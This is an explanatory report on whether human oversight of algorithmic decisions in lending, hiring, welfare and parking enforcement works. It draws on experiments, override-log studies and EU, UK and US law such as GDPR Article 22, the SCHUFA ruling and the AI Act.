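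The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good worker or borrower. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" models also used gender and nationality.

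The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. They were randomly assigned to three groups: 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

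Participants were equally likely to follow the generic model and the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias about nationality. Beforehand, 60% of participants had said they favoured German applicants, although Italian participants tended to favour Italians. Being able to override the model meant that participants could act on these preferences as well as correct unfair recommendations.

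The Commission has described the result in two ways that can both be true. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues put the rate at 55% for both. That is close to the 50% expected from someone who ignored the advice and chose between the two applicants by tossing a coin. Participants often disagreed with the model, but their disagreements did not target its bias.

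The payments may help explain this. Participants earned more if their chosen applicant did well, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% compared with 85%). The researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants, so both may be too high. A participant who noticed the bias therefore had a financial reason to go along with it. Real recruiters and lenders may face similar pressure. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

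A warning and a visible explanation were not enough to make these professionals correct discrimination. The experiment did not test whether paying or instructing them to correct it would have worked.

### What citizens consider fair

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied how people affected by a decision perceive such controls. Yurrita Semperena's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), reports an online experiment about loan applications that varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether applicants could appeal.

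Explanations and the chance to appeal improved perceptions of informational fairness (whether people feel properly informed about a decision) and procedural fairness (whether they consider the process fair). Human oversight had no detectable effect. In this experiment, the human checked only the cases in which the algorithm was unsure, so applicants might reasonably have doubted that anyone would look at their case.

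A second experiment used the scenario of Amsterdam's holiday-rental model. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes, to learn what mattered to them about whoever makes the decision. They then showed 223 people descriptions of a city looking for illegal rentals. The descriptions differed in three ways:

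- an algorithm decided alone, or a human and an algorithm decided together
- the model followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities
- the data were public or not public.

Participants considered the human and algorithm together more capable and more benevolent than the algorithm alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity in the combination. Those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest tended to rate the process as fairer. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own.

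Such ratings partly reflect the comparison people have in mind. Yurrita and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nagtegaal, who asked how fair people found decisions by a human alone and by a human with an algorithm. For complex tasks, participants rated the combination as fairer when each of them saw both options, but not when each saw only one, as a citizen who receives a letter from the city usually does.

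Citizens may also want more than an objection form. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would need to contest a decision by the Amsterdam system. They wanted to talk to officials to understand the decision, to get support from the city and other hosts, and to see who was responsible. The researchers also point out that some earlier appeal designs had not made people feel they had a voice or any influence over the outcome.

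### Satisfied people and wrong results

The fairness experiments measured people's opinions of procedures described to them. They did not measure how many mistakes officials or appeals corrected in real decisions. Someone who reads that "a human and an algorithm decide together" cannot tell whether the human examines each file or approves everything in a few seconds. Given the results of the experiment with recruiters and bankers, it would be unwise to assume that the human corrects mistakes.

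Satisfaction can also rise while results get worse. In their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to make 10 forecasts using the model's forecasts unchanged, changing them by up to 10 percentiles, or changing them without limit. The two groups that could make changes were equally satisfied, and both were more satisfied than the group that could not. But the people who could make unlimited changes made significantly larger errors than those who could make none. Everyone rated their satisfaction before learning how well they had done.

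Officials are often in the same position, because many never find out whether a decision was right. If they like a new override button, an agency may learn that the button is easy to use and that they will not resist the system. To learn whether the button improves decisions, the agency would need to compare outcomes with and without it. To evaluate a correction form for citizens, the agency could put known errors into test files and count how many the procedure removes.

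### When acceptance is a gain in itself

There is a good argument for letting people adjust a model even if their changes never improve it. If the model is better than unaided judgement and people would otherwise refuse to use it, a control that persuades them to accept it will reduce mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues, who make this argument, admit that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but suggest that this may be worth accepting in exchange for fewer errors overall.

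Their third experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the gain. Participants could choose a method for a second round of 10 forecasts. Those who used their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the unchanged model, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely. Because participants chose their own methods, the groups may have differed in other ways. But participants randomly offered limited adjustment also made smaller errors than those offered unlimited adjustment.

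The average error is 18.2 percentiles for people who use the fixed model, 17.9 for those who use a model they can adjust within limits, and 24.5 for those who rely on their own guesses. If 32% of people accept the fixed model and 76% accept the adjustable one, as in the laboratory, the average error of the whole group is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5 percentiles with the fixed model and 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 19.5 with the adjustable one. Nearly all of the gain comes from the people who stop relying on their own guesses.

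The same reasoning shows how much harm the adjustments could do before the control stopped being worthwhile. If H is the average error of people's own forecasts, M is the model's error and a is the error that adjustments add, a rise in acceptance from u₀ to u₁ reduces the total error only if

a < (1 − u₀/u₁) × (H − M).

With the figures above, the limit is (1 − 32/76) × 6.3, or about 3.6 percentiles. Free adjustment added about 2 percentiles, which is less than this limit. But if the model is no better than the people using it, H − M is zero and greater acceptance brings no gain. An organisation that could require everyone to use the model unchanged would do better than either group, with an error of 18.2, provided nobody had relevant information that the model lacked.

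So the argument depends on evidence that the model is better. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, in which statistical predictions were on average 10% more accurate than human ones. But the three studies of reoffending that tracked accuracy found people and statistics about equally accurate. In a later experiment by Dressel and Farid, people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as the commercial tool COMPAS. Critics pointed out that these participants, unlike judges, had learned the right answer after every case. Without that feedback, people did worse than the algorithm.

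It also matters whether officials know something the model doesn't. The student forecasters had the same facts as the model, so limiting them to small adjustments did little harm. Allegheny's hotline staff had information the model lacked, and some of the scores they saw were more than 12 points too low. A two-point adjustment would not have corrected errors that large. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than the algorithm, so there is a better case for encouraging them to accept its scores.

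According to research that Yurrita and colleagues cite, citizens are more likely to comply and cooperate with authorities whose procedures they consider fair. That is a benefit, and people who are correctly refused also deserve an explanation and a hearing. But someone who is wrongly refused may lose out if a pleasant procedure persuades her to accept the decision. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants, 30 of them appeal, and 20 win. The lender then introduces a friendlier explanation. Satisfaction rises, but of the next 100 wrongly refused applicants only 15 appeal and 10 win, so the number of uncorrected refusals rises from 80 to 90.

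## What recorded overrides and corrections reveal about a model

An override or a correction usually helps one person, but if an agency records many of them, the pattern can expose a fault that affects many more. Suppose a city receives 80 corrections from residents in March, and 60 are to move-in dates, all wrongly recorded as 1 January. The city's software has probably been filling in missing dates with a default. If only 3% of the people affected complained, about 2,000 records are wrong. Repairing the software and reloading the dates would also help the people who never noticed the error.

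Officials' decisions can also reveal faults. If Allegheny County had logged each score with its inputs, an analyst might have found the database fault sooner by noticing that staff kept investigating families for whom the tool had counted no earlier reports.

### Five loops in Amsterdam

*Contestable Camera Cars* proposes where such patterns should go. In 2022, its researchers showed 17 Amsterdam civil servants a two-minute video about an imaginary car that uses cameras to find rubbish, then asked what would make such systems open to dispute. In the model they drew from the answers, citizens elect policy-makers, developers turn policy into software, and the software and city staff make decisions about citizens, with five feedback loops running back from citizens.

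| Loop | What feeds it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One citizen's appeal | The decision about her |
| 2 | Citizens who take part in development | The software |
| 3 | Citizens who take part in policy-making | The policy |
| 4 | All decisions and appeals together | The software |
| 5 | All decisions and appeals together | The policy |

A city needs both loops 4 and 5, because improving the software doesn't fix a bad rule. Amsterdam's parking enforcement cars read number plates and look them up in a national register, and drivers have five minutes after the scan to pay. If many drivers object because the camera misread their plates, developers can improve the software. But if drivers at one car park object because the walk to the payment machine takes eight minutes, the software is working correctly and policy-makers have to change the time limit.

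In 2022, Amsterdam had only parts of this. Staff who reviewed enforcement cases could report a flaw through a service system connected to the developers' own software, but citizens could not. The city also had no way to use citizens' feedback to retrain a model. Some civil servants said citizens' reports did reach the city, but its fragmented departments failed to act on them. One thought ten similar complaints should be enough to prompt a check: "There might be something wrong so let us look at that." The researchers described the feedback loops a city would need but did not build or test them, so their work does not show how well the loops would work.

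### What an override log must hold

An agency needs an override log to find such patterns. The log records every change along with the score first shown. The table shows a possible entry for the Bakkers, the invented Amsterdam household whose score rose because of a neighbour's old case.

| What the log holds | The Bakkers' entry | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 64% | See which scores officials distrust |
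| Model version | 3.1 | Link a fault to an update |
| Inputs as the model received them | One past case, large flat | Find data that the disputed cases share |
| Change | Lowered to 35% | See the direction and size of disagreements |
| Reason | Past case belongs to 1B | Separate false data from a poor model |
| Author and office | Officer 12, west district | Tell one official's habit from a wider problem |
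| Later outcome | Inspector found no violation | Check whether the official was right |

For scores that officials accepted, the agency must keep the same data as for those they overrode, except the change and the reason, so that it can calculate override rates. If the model scored 1,000 large flats and 100 small ones, and officials overrode 50 scores for large flats and 10 for small ones, the override rate was higher for small flats (10%) than for large ones (5%), even though large flats had more overrides.

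Much of the research on override logs comes from hospitals, where software interrupts doctors and nurses with alerts they can override. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) investigated whether the reasons staff type when they override an alert can reveal that the alert is broken. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, the idea arose by chance when a student researcher at their hospital group was reviewing overrides and noticed odd comments, which led to the discovery of five malfunctions.

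The researchers then examined every alert rule with at least 10 comments. Through the comments, they found malfunctions in 26% of all the rules in use, which *Cranky comments* treats as a minimum. A simple text classifier used the comments to rank the rules by how likely they were to be malfunctioning, and 17 of its top 20 were. The researchers suggest that hospitals with little money search the comments for a list of words that express irritation.

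Recorded overrides can help people learn about a model only if staff write down useful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals. Staff there gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. For another 43.3%, they picked "physician approved override" from a menu, which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

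A genuine reason for an override may also have nothing to do with an error. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Staff overrode it 742 times, 650 of them because they first wanted to repeat the measurement, read the patient's chart or talk to the patient. A menu of reasons for overriding a risk score should therefore separate "I need to check first" from "the data are wrong" and "I know something the score leaves out".

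### Patterns by office, group, data source and time

Staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, looked for faulty alerts by sorting six months of overrides by site, role, department and date. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had a consistently high override rate, and some of these had design faults. For example, staff overrode 98% of the alerts about suicidal patients generated by a rule that relied on old diagnoses such as depression, whatever the reason for the current admission.

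Overrides of the other three alerts rose sharply. One warned that a patient wasn't receiving the right precautions against infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around the same time.

Patterns in overrides of a risk score are similarly ambiguous.

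| Pattern in the log | Possible fault | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One office overrides far more often | Its local records are wrong | Its manager encourages overrides |
| Officials mostly lower single parents' scores | The model overestimates their risk | Officials favour them |
| Most of the changed scores use one address register | The register or its data feed is faulty | The register covers more difficult cases |
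| Overrides triple within a week | An update broke something | A new rule or new staff |

Citizens' corrections raise the same problem. The Dutch magazine Linda reports research by the broadcaster NOS on objections to fines from parking-enforcement cars. Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of them, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. The Hague may issue fewer wrong fines, or its staff may be harder to persuade. The cities could find out by having staff from The Hague and Utrecht judge the same sample of objections.

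NL Times' *Thousands of parking tickets from camera scanning cars withdrawn per year* attributes errors to wrong time stamps and mistakes in matching GPS positions to addresses. If successful objections cluster along the edge of a paid-parking zone, address matching is the first thing to check.

An analyst who looks at enough combinations of office, data field and month will also find patterns that mean nothing. With 20 offices, 10 data fields and 12 months, there are 2,400 combinations, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 24 of them even if nothing was wrong. The agency should therefore check whether a pattern recurs in new data, and examine some of the files, before it changes the model.

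### Were the officials right to release 100 cases?

A log without outcomes shows where officials disagree with a model, but not who is right. Suppose a model flags 1,000 cases and officials decide not to investigate 100 of them, but the agency then checks all 1,000 anyway.

| | Cases | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by officials | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Not released | 900 | 300 | 33% |
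| All flagged cases | 1,000 | 310 | 31% |

The 100 cases that officials released included only 10 violations. A random 100 would have included about 31, and the chance of doing that well by luck is less than 1 in 100,000. The officials' overrides therefore carry information about which cases are harmless.

This does not yet prove that the officials had information the model lacked, because they may simply have released the cases with the lowest scores. If the 100 lowest-scoring cases contain 12 violations, the agency could have done nearly as well by raising the threshold. If they contain 25, the officials noticed something that the score doesn't reflect, and the reasons in the log may show what it was.

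Normally nobody investigates the released cases, so the agency would see only the 300 violations among the other 900. It would see the same 300 if the released cases contained 60 violations and the officials were doing much worse than chance. A random audit can solve this selective-labels problem.

The agency could investigate 20 of the 100 released cases, chosen at random, and would expect to find about two violations. If officials had released cases at random, a sample of 20 would contain two or fewer violations only about 2% of the time, so finding so few would be fairly strong evidence that they had chosen well. The sample would give only a rough estimate of how many violations they had missed. Investigators should not know which cases officials had released, because they might look harder, or less hard, for colleagues' mistakes.

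The audit also burdens citizens, since about 18 of the 20 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable if an investigation means checking paperwork, but less so if it means visiting a family. An agency can reduce the burden by starting with records it already holds, other than those that produced the score.

Overrides also reveal little about cases the model failed to flag, because officials may never see them. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found that malfunctions in hospital software were widespread and often long-lasting, and that missing alerts were particularly hard to detect. Causes included changed codes, software upgrades and faults in other systems. If a changed code made a fraud model ignore a whole category of income, the missing flags would not appear in the override records. To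 find them, the agency would also have to audit a random sample of unflagged cases.

### Why corrections undercount errors

Public bodies rarely publish figures on corrections, but the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) did so in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). The study covers scan cars used for parking enforcement, which check number plates against a register instead of calculating a risk score. A person reviews each possible violation before the city issues a fine, and drivers can object afterwards.

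In the municipalities surveyed, every 1,000 scans led on average to 11 fines and two objections, one of which succeeded. Extrapolated to the whole country, that is 3 to 5 million fines and 300,000 to 450,000 successful objections a year. Cities cancel about 10% of all fines after an objection, and the authority expects the true share of wrong fines to be higher because not everyone objects.

For illustration, the authority assumes that one more fine per 1,000 scans is wrong and that nobody contests it. On that assumption, only 0.2% of scans lead to a wrong fine, but about 15% of fines are wrong. The authority argues that cities should pay attention to the share of fines that are wrong. But the 15% depends on the assumed number of uncontested errors, and some municipalities' figures for successful objections include fines cancelled for other reasons.

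The authority does not name the municipalities, so residents can't look up their own city's record. Its national figures also leave out the override rate, meaning how often the human reviewers rejected a car's result.

Some people leave no record of an error because they don't know about it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that parking fines contain little or no information about the scan cars, so drivers can't know that an algorithm played a part. Others know about the error but have no proof, such as a driver who was unloading a sofa and didn't take a photo. Others don't dare to object. *Contestable Camera Cars* reports that, according to civil servants, the city's procedures can make people feel like offenders, and someone who depends on benefits may have more to fear from annoying an agency.

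The log can also give a misleading picture of where most errors occur, because some groups object less than others. Suppose a city issues 100 wrong fines in a rich district, where 40% of those affected object, and 200 in a poor one, where 10% do. If all the objections succeed, the log will contain 40 errors from the rich district and 20 from the poor one. A city relying on these numbers would fix the rich district's problem first, although the poor district had twice as many errors. Amsterdam's civil servants had seen the same effect in reports of rubbish, which come more often from affluent neighbourhoods, and several were wary of changing systems in direct response to complaints.

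A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works. In *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, the Dutch interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament he had no indications of errors from other automated processes in municipalities. But he also said he did not know which municipalities used scan cars, and he acknowledged that citizens sometimes have to point out the government's mistakes.

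A city could estimate what share of its fines are wrong by rechecking 400 chosen at random, whether or not anyone had objected. If 15% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. But the camera car's photos may not show that a driver was unloading, so the city would need better evidence. Two of the municipalities surveyed always send an officer to the parked car before issuing a fine. If they also asked a remote reviewer to judge the photos, they could count the wrong fines the officers had prevented.

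### Retraining a model on overrides

Retraining a model on overrides to correct its errors can instead make it reproduce the officials' errors. Suppose there are two groups of 100 flagged people, with 30 violations in each. Officials release 20 people from group A, chosen no better than at random, and nobody from group B. If the agency labels everyone released as innocent, it will count about 24 violations in group A and 30 in group B. A model trained on these labels will rate group B as riskier, although the two groups are equally risky.

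Accepted scores can also be misleading when they are used to train or test a model. Agency B in the earlier example accepted 950 of 1,000 recommendations, although 300 of the 1,000 were wrong. If it treated its officials' decisions as the right answers, a new model that repeated every old recommendation would appear to be 95% accurate but actually be 70% accurate. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem in software that recommends products or films. Users can react only to items the software has shown them, so adding their reactions to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding them to the test data makes the problem harder to see.

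A model can also learn its own influence on people. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) explains this effect, called performative prediction, as predictions influencing the outcomes they are supposed to predict. In a simulation reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommender system's positive decisions raised the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and its negative decisions lowered it by 20%. The model started without bias, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, compared with people's real preferences.

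In public services, a high risk score can also prevent the harm it predicts, for example by leading to a visit that makes a child safer. A model retrained on that outcome could then score similar families as low-risk, and they could stop getting help.

Outcomes from random audits are safer training labels than overrides, because neither the score nor an official chose the cases. But random audits do not help if the outcome is a poor measure of what matters, as foster care placement is of a child's safety. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from officials only where they agree with one another, and tests the idea on decisions from a child-abuse hotline.

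They first train a model to predict from recorded data whether staff will investigate a call. They select the calls for which it predicts one decision with high probability, such as 95% or more. Since only one person assesses each call, a confident prediction might reflect one person's habits, for example if the same person works every night shift. So they estimate how much the prediction would change if each person's past decisions counted slightly more, and remove from the selection any call for which one or a few people have too much influence. They use the staff's usual decision as the training label for the calls that remain selected, and keep the recorded outcome as the label for all others.

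The method identified calls that staff consistently treated as high-risk, although the children often did not go into foster care. Training on the combined labels significantly improved precision for such cases. The method can also label families whom staff almost always screen out, for whom no outcome exists.

De-Arteaga and colleagues assume that experts who agree are right, and admit that the data can't confirm this. With a 95% cut-off for agreement, their method doesn't learn a bias that makes staff investigate 60% of one group and 40% of another. But if prejudice leads staff to investigate nearly everyone in one group, the new model will copy them.

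The method also can't learn from what staff hear on the phone. If a decision depends on a detail that only the caller mentioned, the recorded data won't predict that decision with 95% confidence, so the call keeps its old label. Many overrides in Allegheny depended on such details. To use them to improve the model, the county would first have to record what the caller said in a form the model can use.

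## Legal tests for human intervention that is more than a token

An agency whose officials hardly ever change a result may have a legal problem as well as a practical one. EU law generally forbids organisations to make important decisions about people by software alone, and regulators treat a decision as automated if human involvement is only a token. Legislators elsewhere have adopted similar rules, but the rules differ on how much the human has to do.

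### Articles 16 and 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with both kinds of control. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The right to complete data would have suited Tess, the fictional Australian whose recorded income was correct but lacked the dates of her job. But a statement, like the comments on Rotterdam's welfare files, helps only if the model or an official uses it.

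Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on her explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

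An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result. European regulators tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and has to weigh all the relevant information, not just the score.

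A loan applicant can demand a proper review under Article 22 if a clerk rubber-stamps her refusal, but not if a competent official reads her file before refusing her, because the decision is then no longer automated. The first decision should be better when an official has read the file, but that depends on the official.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Another possible way around Article 22 is for one company to calculate the score and another to make the decision. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase some allegedly false entries. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

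The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In the judgment, CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the judges checked three conditions:

- **There has to be a decision.** The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
- **It has to be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score, so this was not in dispute.
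- **It has to affect the person significantly.** Lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all loan applications.

SCHUFA's calculation was therefore itself an automated decision. The judges feared a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions whether or not anyone complains, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The German court doubted that it had one, since the national law on scoring regulated how companies use scores but not how bureaus produce them.

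In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the country's senate, the Dutch government interprets the judgment as applying even when a human makes the final decision. But not every score counts as a decision. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The result could therefore be different where officials often depart from a score.

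The judges did not say how strong the influence must be, and a high refusal rate alone can't show whether a score has enough. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If it also refuses 95 of every 100 with high scores, because it demands a huge deposit, the score makes little difference. If it refuses only 10 of every 100 high scorers, the score probably decides most cases, although lower incomes among low scorers may explain some of the gap. Poland's job-centre profiles would seem to count as decisions under this approach, since they determined what help people could get and counsellors rarely changed them. The mid-Atlantic bail recommendations to detain would be less likely to count, because bail judges overrode more than half of them.

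It is less clear how the law treats scores that select people for investigation. After the judgment, Dutch ministers doubted whether the tax administration's profiling was lawful. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that agencies may select cases by software without a specific law, provided they check for and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The government added, in an answer to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), that agencies may use the selection only to judge whether to act, for instance by asking questions or collecting information. A person must handle the case in a meaningful way before there are any consequences for the citizen.

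Amsterdam's holiday-rental model would probably have met the last condition if the civil servants really examined each report. But the advice depends on treating the investigation as minor. Pepita Ceelie, whose case in Rotterdam stayed open for months, could reasonably say that being investigated had already affected her significantly.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person can find out

An Austrian known as CK could not get a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the company gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed her a better explanation. The company still didn't provide one. The City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

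The new court asked an expert what the company should disclose. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check all this.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide an explanation even if its model is complicated. The judges suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The company would also have to explain why the two assessments of CK differed.

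For the applicant with the false default, such an explanation might read: "One recorded default raised your estimated risk from 4.7% to 18.2%. Without it, we would have recommended approval." She would then know which entry to check. Her rights to see and correct the data come from other parts of the GDPR, which the court linked to this one.

Trade secrets no longer justify a blanket refusal to disclose information. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A regulator or court could also examine fraud criteria this way when an agency can't safely publish them. But the process isn't quick. The EU judgment came more than five years after CK first won in Austria, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

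### How a reviewer can show that she matters

The European guidance left organisations to work out how to prove that their reviewers have more than a token role. To help them, the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drafted *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which drew on research, the few relevant court decisions and its staff's experience. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the draft recommended tracking how often reviewers reject the software's output and testing reviewers with planted errors. It also warned organisations not to shift responsibility onto the reviewer.

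The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes a four-part framework that requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, some organisations that commented on the draft said that nobody can intervene meaningfully when an algorithm relies on data and processes that people can't understand.

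Planting errors in test files is a better test of human review than measuring the override rate, but the results need careful interpretation. Suppose an official reviews 100 test files, half of them with a wrong recommendation. If she rejects 35 of the 50 wrong recommendations and only 5 of the 50 right ones, she is clearly not approving them automatically.

In her real work, only 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If she performs as she did in the test, this is what happens:

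| | Software alone | With the official |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 50 | 15 |
| Right recommendations that she rejects | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 50 | 110 |

She catches 70% of the errors but more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, because there are so many right recommendations that she can reject by mistake. She would improve on the software only if she rejected fewer than 35 of the 950 right recommendations, or 3.7%. An agency could get closer to that rate by reviewing a case again when she rejects a recommendation, instead of treating her rejection as final. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, although wrongly stopping someone's benefit may be far worse than wrongly paying it for another month.

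The law requires a reviewer to have real influence over decisions but doesn't require her to be right, so she can satisfy the legal test and still make decisions worse.

### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that public bodies use to decide on benefits or that lenders use to assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern human control.

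Article 14 requires the makers of a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. In many cases, these organisations must also tell people that the system makes or supports decisions about them.

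Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but not a right to a new decision. It covers significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if an official had the final say. The loan applicant whose file a competent official had read would therefore get an explanation, which she might not get under the rules on automated decisions.

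Simple calculations may not be covered by any of the three articles. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside that definition, despite the harm it did.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't make much use of it before those dates either.

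### What is in force in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may make automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is separate from the package that postponed the AI Act's duties, and the changes of July 2026 did not alter Article 22. The proposal would take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it.

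Britain kept the EU rule when it left the EU, but loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to make most decisions that significantly affect people by software alone, without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation.

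California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If nobody does this, a business making a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan, has to notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request. It also has to let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as offering an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. These rules cover businesses but not public agencies, and federal law governs much of the data in credit reports. A company whose reviewer passes the test has none of these duties, so the rules create the same incentive as Article 22.

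Colorado's 2026 AI law goes further in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the decision, as long as software materially influenced it. It replaced a 2024 law that the state had postponed and that never took effect. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can correct factual errors in her data and ask a human to reconsider, so far as that is commercially reasonable, which gives companies some room to refuse.

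| Law | What it gives the person scored | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 16 | Correction and completion of data | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on automated decisions, with human intervention where an exception allows them | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained overseers who can reverse the output | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, even when an official decides | Little practical use before December 2027 |
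| Britain's 2025 Act | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention | In force |
| California's rules | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Correction of data and human reconsideration | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches fail because people can't do what the policies require of them.

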